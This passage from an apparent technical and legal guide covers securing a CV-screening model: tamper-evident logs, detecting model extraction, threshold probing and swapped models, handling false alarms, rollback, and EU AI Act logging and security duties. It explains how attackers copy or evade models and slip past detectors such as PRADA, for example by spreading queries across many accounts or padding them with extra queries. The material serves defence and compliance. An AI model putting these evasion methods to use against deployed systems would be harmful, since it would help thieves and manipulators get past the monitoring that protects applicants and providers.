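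Backups may still contain copies. If the company encrypts each record with a separate key and keeps the keys out of the backups, destroying one key makes every copy of that record unreadable. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that their own version of this method calculates each record's key from a key for the whole batch, so a deleted key can be recalculated while the batch key still exists. Independent random keys are simpler. The researchers also don't claim that destroying a key always counts as erasure under the GDPR, partly because the remaining data might still point to a person.

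Deleting old records on schedule is easier. When a day's records reach the end of their retention period, the company can delete them all and keep that day's last checkpoint. The head in that checkpoint then becomes the starting value for the rest of the chain.

The right to erasure could give a dishonest company an excuse to remove an embarrassing record, since cᵢ shows that a record existed but not what it contained. If the company and its auditor agree on a deletion rule, such as an age limit, Crosby and Wallach's history tree lets the company prove that it deleted nothing else. Individual requests don't follow such a rule, so a second person should approve each one, and the company should log the deletion in the same chain. The auditor can then check that every digest without a record has a matching deletion entry.

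## Finding attacks in the inference logs

An attack can go unnoticed even when a tamper-evident log preserves every call the attacker makes. A single malicious call to the screening model usually looks normal, because an application goes in and a score comes out. Attacks show up as patterns across many calls, so the company needs programs that search for those patterns and people who can judge the results. NIST's outline for predictive AI describes automated monitoring of all activity on a deployed model, with alerts to staff according to severity, but it doesn't give specific tests or an acceptable rate of false alarms.

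### Signs that someone is copying the model

A thief needs many predictions to copy a model, so the simplest sign of theft is a high volume of requests. The company can group the log entries by caller and compare each employer's daily total with its past totals. A rise from 25 applications a day to 1,000 is worth investigating, but a large retailer may normally send 1,000 a day.

A thief also needs answers from every part of the model, while most employers use only some parts because they hire for a few kinds of job. Suppose the model were a single decision tree with 500 end points. A hospital's applicants might reach 60 of them in a year, so an account that reached 450 in a month would stand out. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, describe an earlier detector that used this kind of coverage. They note that its developers didn't evaluate its false alarm rate, which could be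 high because honest customers can have varied inputs too. For example, a coverage check would wrongly flag a recruitment agency that fills every kind of job.

The third sign is an unusual pattern of distances between queries. Genuine applications differ from each other irregularly, while a program that generates queries often changes values in fixed steps. The keyed digests in the log can't show these distances because they reveal only whether two CVs are identical. The service should use the model's numerical inputs to calculate the distance between queries when each call arrives, and log the result.

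### PRADA's test of distances

Juuti and colleagues' own detector, also called PRADA, became a standard point of comparison for later ones. It relies on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The researchers expected honest queries to behave in a similar way and a thief's artificial queries to deviate from it. Applied to one employer's calls to the screening model, the test would have five steps:

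1. Turn the new application into numbers and note whether the model puts it above or below the threshold of 60.
2. Find its distance to the most similar earlier application on the same side of the threshold, and record that distance.
3. To save memory, keep the application for future comparisons only if it is far enough from those already kept. The cut-off is the average of their recorded distances minus one standard deviation.
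4. After recording more than 100 distances, discard any that are more than three standard deviations from the average, and calculate the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W for the rest.
5. Raise an alarm if W is below a chosen value δ.

The statistic measures how well the distances fit a bell curve:

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in ascending order, x̄ is their average, and aᵢ are constants derived from the values a normal distribution would produce. The result is 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution perfectly.

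Five distances are too few for a real test, but they show how it works. For five values, the constants are −0.6646, −0.2413, 0, 0.2413 and 0.6646. If an honest employer's distances are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, then

W = (0.6646 × 6 + 0.2413 × 2)² / 20 ≈ 0.999

If a thief makes four queries in fixed steps of 1 and then starts again from a different CV, the distances might be 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9:

W = (0.6646 × 8)² / 51.2 ≈ 0.552

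With δ at 0.9, only the thief's account would cause an alarm.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on image classifiers. On handwritten digits, it detected three attacks after 120, 130 and 5,560 queries, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, the detection threshold (δ) that avoided false alarms missed one of four attacks. A higher δ caught that attack after 440 queries, but caused many false alarms on series of photographs of the same sign, like those a car takes as it approaches. An employer whose applicants all come from one training course might cause similar false alarms. A thief who knew how PRADA worked could evade it by adding extra queries, but would need roughly three to ten for every query in the attack.

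### Copying a tabular model with 1,000 queries

Hiring models usually work with tables of numbers and categories, not images. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, copied five types of model on six tabular datasets, with at most 1,000 queries per copy. On average, the copies matched the original's answer on 80.1% of new inputs. For models predicting income from census data, agreement was 87.5% for random forests, 86.4% for logistic regression and 71.2% for decision trees. About three-quarters of the people in that dataset were in the lower income group, so even a copy that always predicted the lower group would agree with a good model most of the time.

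The attacker in these tests had a few realistic inputs, knew the type of model and received full probabilities. A rival recruitment company could easily have such inputs and know the model type. The tests didn't include XGBoost or any detector. 1,000 queries spread over 40 days wouldn't exceed an average employer's usual volume.

Explanations can also help someone steal a model. Some services report which features influenced a prediction and the range each value falls in. In one of Magara and colleagues' tests, hiding those ranges cut an older attack's agreement from 80.4% to 39.5%, but their new attack reached 91.6% without any explanations. Advice such as "two more years' experience would have put you over the threshold" is riskier. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, one attack used such advice to copy decision trees exactly, often with far fewer queries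 than an earlier method. The screening company can still give applicants this advice, but it shouldn't let an employer's software request it thousands of times.

### Spreading the queries over many accounts

PRADA examines one customer at a time, so a thief with many accounts can keep each account below its minimum of 100 distances. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, measured this with two attacks of 200 queries each on an image classifier. PRADA detected 84% and 83% of the queries when they came from one account, and none when they came from 100 accounts, because each account made only two queries.

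The researchers' detector, FlowGuard, checks how closely each query resembles legitimate data, regardless of who sent it. It caught 96.5% and 100% of the attack queries in both arrangements, but also flagged 17% of legitimate ones. At that rate, the screening company would have to investigate 8,500 legitimate applications every day. The experiment had only one run per condition and used artificial queries. A thief who submitted real CVs would probably get past FlowGuard, and *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA also fails to detect copying with natural inputs.

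Another approach is to test all recent traffic together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a window of 1,500 queries with earlier honest traffic. If S is the average similarity between two sets of queries, their measure is

S(new, new) + S(old, old) − 2 × S(new, old)

The result is near zero when both sets come from the same population. On queries to language services, including text classifiers, the detector had a false alarm rate of 0.3% and caught every window that contained only attack queries. It caught 59% of windows in which 5% of the queries were attacks. A version of PRADA adapted to the same test caught 18.9% of those windows, with a false alarm rate of 7.3%.

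The screening service receives 1,500 queries in about 43 minutes. A thief would have to send 75 of them to reach 5%, but 1,000 queries spread over 40 days make up 0.05% of the traffic. Testing all employers' queries together would therefore almost certainly miss a slow thief.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, searched records of chatbot conversations for groups of accounts working together. Monitors that examined each account separately caught almost nothing. Detectors that looked for groups caught simple attacks in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms, but in those tests at least 14% of the monitored accounts were hostile. Khilar found no usable detector when the share was 2.5% or less. Two hostile employers among 2,000 would be a share of 0.1%, well below that level.

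The screening company has an advantage over a public chatbot because its customers sign contracts and pay invoices. Inventing 100 employers is much harder than registering 100 email addresses. Checking that each new customer is a real business, and looking for shared bank accounts or addresses, will probably stop more distributed copying than any statistical test.

### Probing near the threshold

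Someone trying to push an application over the threshold sends many versions of it and watches how the score changes. The log will then contain near-identical applications from one caller, with scores clustered around 60. The company can count these calls for each employer and compare the count with the usual number for the same kind of job.

The detector has to work quickly. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) attacked tabular classifiers that returned a decision but no score. They succeeded more than 95% of the time within ten rounds of changes, including against XGBoost on credit card applications. A round can take several queries, but a detector that waits for 100 queries may still be too late. Their method could alter most fields freely, whereas a job applicant may have to defend the changes to their CV in an interview.

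*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that reduces false alarms by combining two signs of an attack. It first finds groups of similar queries, then tests whether each answer is statistically related to the ones before it. The second test helps distinguish an attacker, who chooses each query in response to earlier answers, from a legitimate source of similar queries, such as a security camera. On two image datasets, the detector found attacks after an average of 20 and 45 queries. In a separate test on each dataset, it flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 legitimate ones. An older detector that used only similarity flagged nearly two-thirds of the legitimate sequences.

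A careful applicant can avoid these checks by sending each version of their CV to a different employer. The screening log uses a different applicant code for each employer, so an investigator would have to compare the CVs to connect the attempts.

### Detecting a swapped model

A program can use one database query, with no statistics, to compare the model digest in every inference record with the releases in the administrative log. If an unapproved digest appears, or an old one returns without a rollback order, someone has changed the model or made a serious mistake.

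An intruder who controls the serving process can log the approved digest while running another model, so the scores are the main clue. Suppose 70% of applications normally score below 60. With 50,000 applications a day, chance alone would move that figure by only about 0.2 percentage points. Real days vary much more, for example when a large employer opens a graduate scheme or a factory closes, so the company should compare each day with similar past days. It should do this separately for each country, because a raised threshold in one country would barely affect the overall figures.

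Rescoring gives much stronger evidence. Every day, the company can take a random sample of saved applications, score them with the approved files on a separate machine, and compare the results with the scores that employers received. The screening model always gives the same score for the same input, so any difference needs an explanation. If a swapped model changed 2% of scores, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them with a probability of

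1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Like the tests before release, the sample would probably miss a rare backdoor. The sample must come from real calls, because an intruder could recognise a fixed set of test applications and return the correct scores for them.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose two of the 2,000 employers are trying to copy the model, and a detector catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. On average, it produces 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 true alarms and 0.01 × 1,998 ≈ 20 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

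1.8 / (1.8 + 19.98) ≈ 8.3%

or about one in twelve. The detector isn't bad, but thieves are rare. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would leave 1.62 true alarms and 0.2 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, a single legitimate event often sets off both tests. For example, a new customer's first upload may be both large and varied.

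Published false alarm rates also use different units. Juuti and colleagues counted false alarms per block of 50 queries, so their rate of 0.1% at the higher δ would mean about one a day at the screening company. Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.3% is per window of 1,500 queries, which would mean one every ten days. A company should convert these rates into alarms per week before choosing a detector.

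An alarm about a customer should therefore start an investigation, not a suspension. An analyst can check whether the applicants exist, whether the employer has ever reported an interview, and whether its payment details match another account's, then phone the customer. At half an hour each, 22 cases would take 11 hours. Khilar also recommends human review before any enforcement.

An unapproved digest is different, because two files won't differ by statistical accident. The company can let software stop that server immediately.

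### Drift, bulk uploads and honest tests

Applications change for ordinary reasons, such as a recession or a new qualification. This gradual change, known as drift, can make the model less accurate without any attack.

| Event | Typical pattern in the log | Do saved applications still get the same scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift | Applications to many employers change over weeks | Yes |
| Bulk upload | One employer's volume jumps, then returns to normal | Yes |
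| Extraction | One account covers an unusually wide range of applications | Yes |
| Probing | Near-identical applications score close to 60 | Yes |
| Swapped model | Scores change suddenly, with no release | **No** |

A legitimate bulk upload is hard to distinguish from an attempt to copy the model using real CVs. An employer that joins the service and submits 10,000 old applications overnight generates more than enough data to train a copy. Later activity is more informative, because an honest employer goes on to interview people and report the outcomes, which a thief would have to invent. The company can ask customers to announce large uploads in advance, but an announcement doesn't prove good intentions.

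Responsible customers can also look like attackers. An employer checking the model for discrimination might send pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, which closely resembles probing. In Khilar's experiments, honest groups testing a model set off one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did. The company should let employers register such tests, since blocking them would weaken accountability for the model.

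### Limiting queries and hiding detail

Rate limits slow an attack but rarely stop it. If the company let each employer send ten times its usual volume, an average employer could still make 1,000 queries in four days. A much lower limit would delay real applicants during busy hiring periods. Limits work best when they give analysts time to investigate and customers can quickly request a higher limit.

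The service could also return less detailed scores. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, one of ten bands up to 3.3 bits, and a yes or no up to one bit. Reducing the detail helps less than these figures suggest. Juuti and colleagues found that hiding the probabilities had almost no effect on how well copied models matched the original, although it made the copies less useful for preparing evasion attacks. Kazoom and colleagues carried out evasion attacks using only the model's decision.

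Bands of five points are probably reasonable anyway, since a recruiter has little reason to prefer a 72 to a 71. Showing only a yes or no would remove the ranking that employers pay for. The log must keep the exact score, whatever employers see.

Juuti and colleagues also suggest giving wrong answers to suspected thieves, to spoil their copies of the model. This would be indefensible for a hiring model. If the company did it after every alarm, 20 honest employers would receive false scores for about 500 real applicants a day. The defence may also fail, because a thief can ignore the altered probabilities and use only the most likely answer. *D-ADD* reports that defences which alter the probabilities but leave the most likely answer correct give almost no protection against this.

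Suspending an account is appropriate once an analyst has good evidence of an attack. The suspension should block the account's access to the model without deleting its data, and the employer should still be able to read applications, though without scores. Suspension doesn't recover a copy of the model that a thief has already finished making, so the company may need the log to support a legal claim.

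### Rollback and evidence

Suppose the daily sample reveals that a swapped model has been running for two days and has produced 100,000 scores. The company has to restore the service quickly without destroying the evidence:

1. Disconnect the affected servers from customers and the network, but leave them switched on, because the intruder's model may exist only in memory.
2. Start clean servers with new credentials and the approved model, after checking its manifest and signatures.
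3. Find every call from the affected period by its time, since the intruder may have falsified the digests.
4. Rescore those applications with the approved model, starting with people whose score was below 60, and tell employers which results have changed.

If 3% of the applications moved across the threshold, 3,000 people would have been misclassified. Some employers may already have rejected applicants, so the corrections are urgent.

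The previous version isn't always a safe replacement. If the cause was poisoned training data, several earlier models may have learned from the same data. The provenance records show which versions were trained before that data was added, and the company should restore one of those. If no safe version exists, recruiters can read applications in order of arrival until the company has trained a new model.

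The company should also suspend the scheduled deletion of relevant log entries, or the earliest signs of the attack could disappear during the investigation. It should copy the entries to write-once storage, hash the copy, send the digest to its outside auditor, and record everyone who handles the evidence. The copy should include the administrative and security logs, which may show whose credential the intruder used. A second person should approve which CVs to keep and set a date for reviewing that decision.

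## What the law requires of security and logging

The company can investigate a swapped model only if it has kept the right records for months beforehand. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires some of those records and protection against attacks. The Act sets the results a system must achieve and mostly leaves the methods to the provider, so these requirements don't mention hashes, digital signatures or two-person approval.

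Parts of the Act already apply, but its security and logging requirements won't bind the screening company until 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, gives the current wording.

| Article | Main duty | Who has the duty |
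|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build a system that can record events automatically | Provider |
| 15 | Build a system that resists attacks | Provider |
| 18 | Keep the technical documentation for ten years | Provider |
| 19 | Keep logs for at least six months | Provider, for logs it controls |
| 26(5) | Monitor the system and report risks and incidents | Deployer |
| 26(6) | Keep logs for at least six months | Deployer, for logs it controls |
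| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Provider, or a deployer that can't reach the provider |

Under Article 25, a deployer that puts its own name on the screening model, such as a recruitment agency, takes on the provider's duties unless a contract allocates them differently. The original company must then give the agency technical documentation and access, and tell it about known failures.

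### Article 15 and attacks by outsiders

Under Article 15(5), a high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five AI-specific problems:

- data poisoning;
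- model poisoning, which the Act describes as tampering with pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, or inputs designed to make the model fail;
- confidentiality attacks, such as model extraction;
- model flaws, which the article doesn't define.

This list of attacks doesn't clearly include swapping the finished model file, because the file is a product of training, not a component used in it. The general duty still covers a swap by an outsider, since the swap changes the system's outputs. That duty is therefore the main legal basis for checking hashes and protecting the registry.

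Article 15(1) separately requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's life, whoever the attacker is, so it covers a dishonest employee even though the words "third parties" could seem to exclude one. A provider that protected its model against outsiders but let any engineer replace it would have a weak case for compliance. Recital 76, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that providers should take account of the underlying computer infrastructure as well as the model and its data. Recitals explain a law without creating duties of their own, but this one makes it hard to argue that a provider can ignore its servers and passwords.

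The Act's clearest requirement for access control is in Article 4a, which lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias if they have no other effective way to do so. They must strictly control and document access to the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. The article already applies, so the screening company needs these controls now if it uses applicants' ethnicity to test its model for bias.

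Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, in systems that "continue to learn" after release. The screening model stays the same between releases, so the company could argue that the rule doesn't apply, but each new version learns from employers' decisions that the previous version influenced. If an attacker swaps in a model that wrongly gives good applicants low scores, few of them will get interviews, and the next training set will record them as failures or leave them out. After an attack, the company should check the affected outcomes before training on them, whether or not the article requires it.

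Article 25(4) requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts most publicly available open-source components, so the volunteers who maintain a free machine learning library don't have to sign such an agreement. The screening company remains responsible for a poisoned library even though it can't demand help from the library's maintainers.

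### Does Article 12 require a record of every prediction?

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Logging must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. It must therefore capture events relevant to three aims:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
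- helping the provider monitor the system after release;
- helping deployers monitor the system in use.

A separate paragraph covers remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watch list. They must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

The text doesn't specify whether a hiring model has to record every score. On a narrow reading, it has to record only events that matter for one of the three aims, such as a changed threshold, an unreadable CV or a sudden rise in rejections. The separate rule for biometric systems supports this reading, because the EU wouldn't have needed to require start and end times for them if the general rule already required a full record of every use.

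Even the biometric rule doesn't clearly require a record of every comparison. Suppose a camera runs from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., compares 50,000 faces with a watch list and finds ten matches. If the whole session counts as one use, the required record contains one start time, one end time, the database, ten inputs and the names of the people who checked the matches. It would be odd if a hiring system, which has less strict logging rules under the Act, had to keep 50,000 individual records. Data protection law also favours collecting less data.

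The main argument for a broader reading is that nobody can tell in advance which predictions will matter. A score of 58 that looks ordinary when the model produces it may become evidence of discrimination a year later, when an analyst finds that people from one ethnic group consistently scored two points lower than similar applicants. A log limited to obvious warnings would not include that score.

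The biometric paragraph also sets a minimum for one kind of system. It doesn't say that other systems may record less, and their logs must still achieve the three aims. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, connects a log of inference events to all three: finding inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, detecting drift, and monitoring operation. This shows that such a log is useful, but not that the law requires one.

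*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is insufficient when people and AI systems make high-risk decisions together. Many serious failures come from poor oversight or confusion over who is responsible, which such a log doesn't show. This supports recording what recruiters do with each score, but a duty to do so is harder to find in the wording of Article 12, which is about events in the system.

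The narrow reading of Article 12 is probably right as a rule for all high-risk systems. The article, like the CEN draft on logging, ties the level of traceability to the system's purpose, and a factory model can be traceable without a record of every prediction. But a hiring model judges each person separately, and its provider would struggle to show that a partial log can reveal discrimination. Storing a complete log for the screening model is cheap, so the company has little reason to test the narrow reading in court.

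Article 86 also makes complete records useful, even if Article 12 doesn't require them. It gives people significantly affected by a high-risk system's output the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. An employer would struggle to answer a job applicant without knowing the applicant's score and the threshold.

A provider could read the phrase "technically allow for" as permission to ship a system with logging switched off, which would defeat the purpose of the articles that require companies to keep the logs. Where employers run the model themselves, the provider should switch logging on by default and say in the instructions for use that it must stay on. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow those instructions, and Article 13 requires the provider to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

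Article 12 also doesn't require a tamper-evident log. Read literally, it would allow a file that any administrator could edit. Article 15 might cover changes to the log by outsiders, but a provider's own deletions are harder to fit under either article.

The Commission may settle some of these questions in guidelines. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations will come later.

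### Six months for logs and ten years for documents

Articles 19 and 26(6) give providers and deployers almost the same duty to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The Act's main example of such law is data protection law. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the company has to justify the one it chooses.

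Who controls the logs depends on how the company delivers the model. If the company hosts the service, it controls the inference log and must keep it. An employer controls the logs on its own systems, though its ordinary recruitment records may not count as logs under the AI Act. If an employer runs the model on its own machines and sends no logs back to the company, the employer must keep them.

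The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a hiring model. If the model scores an applicant on 4 December 2027, the company could delete the record in early June 2028. If the applicant learned of possible discrimination that autumn, the record would already be gone. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so the minimum isn't a safe default.

Article 18 requires providers to keep documents much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. This applies to the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the EU declaration of conformity (the provider's formal statement that the system complies) and any decisions or approved changes from a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess systems independently. If the provider goes bankrupt, national rules determine how these documents remain available.

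The list doesn't include logs or model files. A provider could therefore keep a manifest for ten years but delete the model after one. An investigator would then have a digest but no model to compare it with. The company should keep every approved model for ten years too.

The company releases a new version every month, and the Act doesn't specify whether each version starts a new ten-year period. Counting from each version's release is safer. The company would then keep the documents for a version released in June 2032 until June 2042.

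Under Article 21, a provider that receives a reasoned request from a regulator must supply the documentation that shows the system complies and give access to the logs it controls. A bank that provides or uses a high-risk system keeps its logs with the records that financial services law requires.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

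- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider has to report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

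A swapped model that misclassified 3,000 applicants would not automatically count as a serious incident. Lowering women's scores would probably breach EU law on equal treatment, while changing scores at random would harm the applicants but not necessarily breach a law on fundamental rights. The company needs the individual scores to tell which happened, which is another reason to log all of them.

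Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the cause. The provider should still be able to disconnect and preserve the affected servers and start clean ones, but wiping and reusing the affected servers would break this rule.

An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it has reason to think using the model as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also stop using the model. Article 20 separately requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system it has reason to think doesn't comply, and to tell deployers. That duty applies even if nobody has suffered serious harm.

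### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It leaves the wording of Articles 12, 15, 18, 19, 26 and 73 unchanged, but changes when they apply and amends some of the provisions around them.

| Type of high-risk system | Example | New date |
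|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone system in Annex III | The screening model | 2 December 2027 |
| System in a regulated product in Annex I | Diagnostic software in a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Meanwhile, the GDPR already requires the company to keep the CVs appropriately secure.

The start date for incident reports is less clear, but the more natural reading is that the duty has no practical effect on the screening company until December 2027. The duty is in Article 73, which concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III of the Act, which has been postponed. However, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the delay covers only Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which has applied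 since 2 August 2026. A company that has an incident before December 2027 should still take legal advice.

Older systems get a further exemption. If the company put its model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once it significantly changes the design. According to the regulation's recitals, further units of the same type and model also qualify if their design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so the exemption is temporary if the company sells to city councils.

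Monthly retraining makes the exemption hard to use because the regulation doesn't give a precise test for a significant design change. Training the same code on new data may not count as one, while adding new inputs or using a different kind of model probably would. The exemption also gives providers a reason to postpone redesigns, including ones that would make the system more secure. The screening company would do better to prepare for December 2027 and treat the exemption as a fallback.

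The regulation also moves machinery into a group of products that the AI Act mostly doesn't regulate directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for security, log retention and incident reports to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A model that shuts down overheating machines to prevent injuries will almost certainly count as a safety component, but a factory maintenance model that only improves efficiency won't unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

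The Commission's AI Office now supervises systems built into very large online platforms, and many systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them. Providers of these systems report serious incidents to the AI Office. The screening company trains its own specialised model and would report to a national authority instead.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

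The word "appropriate" appears throughout these articles, and harmonised standards are meant to help providers work out what it requires. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and publishes a reference to each finished standard in the *Official Journal*. Authorities then assume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"), but they can still show that it doesn't.

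The standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to describe in its quality management system how else it will meet the requirements. This is more work and leaves more room for disagreement.

The presumption is particularly useful to the screening company because, under the Act, providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the model before release. An authority may first examine the security measures after something has gone wrong. A recognised standard would then support the company's claim of compliance much better than its own opinion would.

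European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows how late the standards are. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By late October 2026, only the quality management standard was finished, and it doesn't give a presumption of conformity with Article 12 or Article 15.

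### The draft cybersecurity standard and its main gap

The standard intended for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. CEN issued it in May 2026 as a draft for its members to comment on. The draft has no legal effect, and its contents may change.

Under the draft, a provider first describes the system's assets and circumstances, then identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. It then chooses measures for the five problems that Article 15 names. The draft sets separate requirements for each problem, covering prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. It also covers tests for poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, and requires pass criteria for those tests. A provider that can't reasonably use a technique may use another if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation.

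This would give the screening company a useful method for dealing with poisoned applications or a customer who tries to copy the model. But CEN limits the draft to AI-specific security. Conventional security of the supporting computer systems still applies, but the draft puts it "outside the scope of this document" and leaves it to other standards.

That is a large omission, because many of the controls in a secure pipeline are conventional, including account security, permissions on the model registry and log protection. The draft doesn't bring in a general security standard indirectly either, because it lists no normative references (other standards that a user must also apply). An annex recommends including AI in the organisation's information security management system, but that annex is informative, not binding.

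If the EU adopts the draft unchanged and the screening company follows it perfectly, the company would have a presumption of conformity for the AI-specific matters the standard covers. The presumption wouldn't cover its account security, and the company could still have a shared ml-admin account with full permissions. The planned logging standard includes a clause on protecting logs, which may fill part of the gap. For the rest, the company can use an established information security management standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. Certification would be good evidence, but wouldn't by itself create a presumption under the AI Act.

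### Rules for digital products, medical devices and banks

Other laws are more specific about some of the controls. The table shows which ones they ask for explicitly.

| Rules | Limits on access | File integrity | Records of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only for sensitive data used to correct bias | Not named | Event logs, but perhaps not every prediction |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | **Required** | **Required**, without naming a method | Not named; requires records of security activity |
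| EU medical device rules | **Required** | Not named | Not named |
| US medical device guidance | Recommended | Recommended, including cryptographic checks | Not named; recommends security logs |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Expected for model code | Expects controls on code changes, without naming hashes | Not named; expects comparisons with outcomes |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It requires protection against unauthorised access and unauthorised changes to data, programs and configuration. Products must also record relevant internal activity, such as access to data and changes to it, although users can opt out. Most of the Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring systems.

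The Digital Omnibus amends Article 42 of the AI Act to link it to the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its conditions counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Union says this applies only to the extent that the declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements, so a provider must still address data poisoning. The link doesn't cover the AI Act's requirements for accuracy or logging.

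This route could fill the gap in prEN 18282 for software that employers install on their own machines. It probably won't help the screening company's hosted service, even if that service runs the same model, because the Cyber Resilience Act generally covers remote services only when they are part of a product.

Medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act and have their own security rules. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires protection, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop a device from working as intended. Software developers must also follow the state of the art in information security. The regulation doesn't specify hashes or a log of each prediction. Devices that count as high-risk AI will also have to meet the AI Act from August 2028, but the Commission can limit duties that medical law already covers equally well.

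In the United States, federal law requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to plan for new vulnerabilities and to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components. The FDA's more detailed guidance recommends authentication, cryptographic checks on software, and logs of security events. It comes closest to recommending all three groups of controls, but it isn't binding, and a log of security events doesn't have to include the model's predictions.

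Bank supervisors worry mainly about models that are wrong. Their best-known guidance is SR 11-7, which the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It called for independent validation of models and for controls that let only approved people change model code, with an auditable log of every change. It also called for comparing forecasts with actual outcomes, which a bank can't do unless it keeps the forecasts. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank should check which version applies to it.

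EU banks must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and covers their computer systems in general. It requires them to limit access to what people need for legitimate tasks, and its detailed rules require them to protect logs against tampering and deletion. A bank that uses a credit-scoring model therefore already has a more explicit duty to protect its logs than the screening company will have under Article 12.

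## Writing the controls into the technical documentation

An authority that wants to know how the screening company protects its model will start with the technical documentation. The Act's main instruction about security in that documentation is point 2(h) of the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, which requires only that it contain the "cybersecurity measures put in place". A provider could write "access controls, hashes and logs" and argue that it had complied.

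A list of three nouns would still fall short of Article 11, because authorities could not assess the system's compliance from it. The article, which the European Union amended in July 2026, requires documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities the information they need to assess it "in a clear and comprehensive form".

Point 7 of Annex IV requires the provider to list the harmonised standards it has applied or, if it has applied none, to describe in detail how it meets the requirements. No harmonised standard covers logging or cybersecurity yet, so a provider writing its documentation now must describe in detail how it meets the requirements for both. CEN's catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date for the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, but the provider can't list it as harmonised until the Commission cites it.

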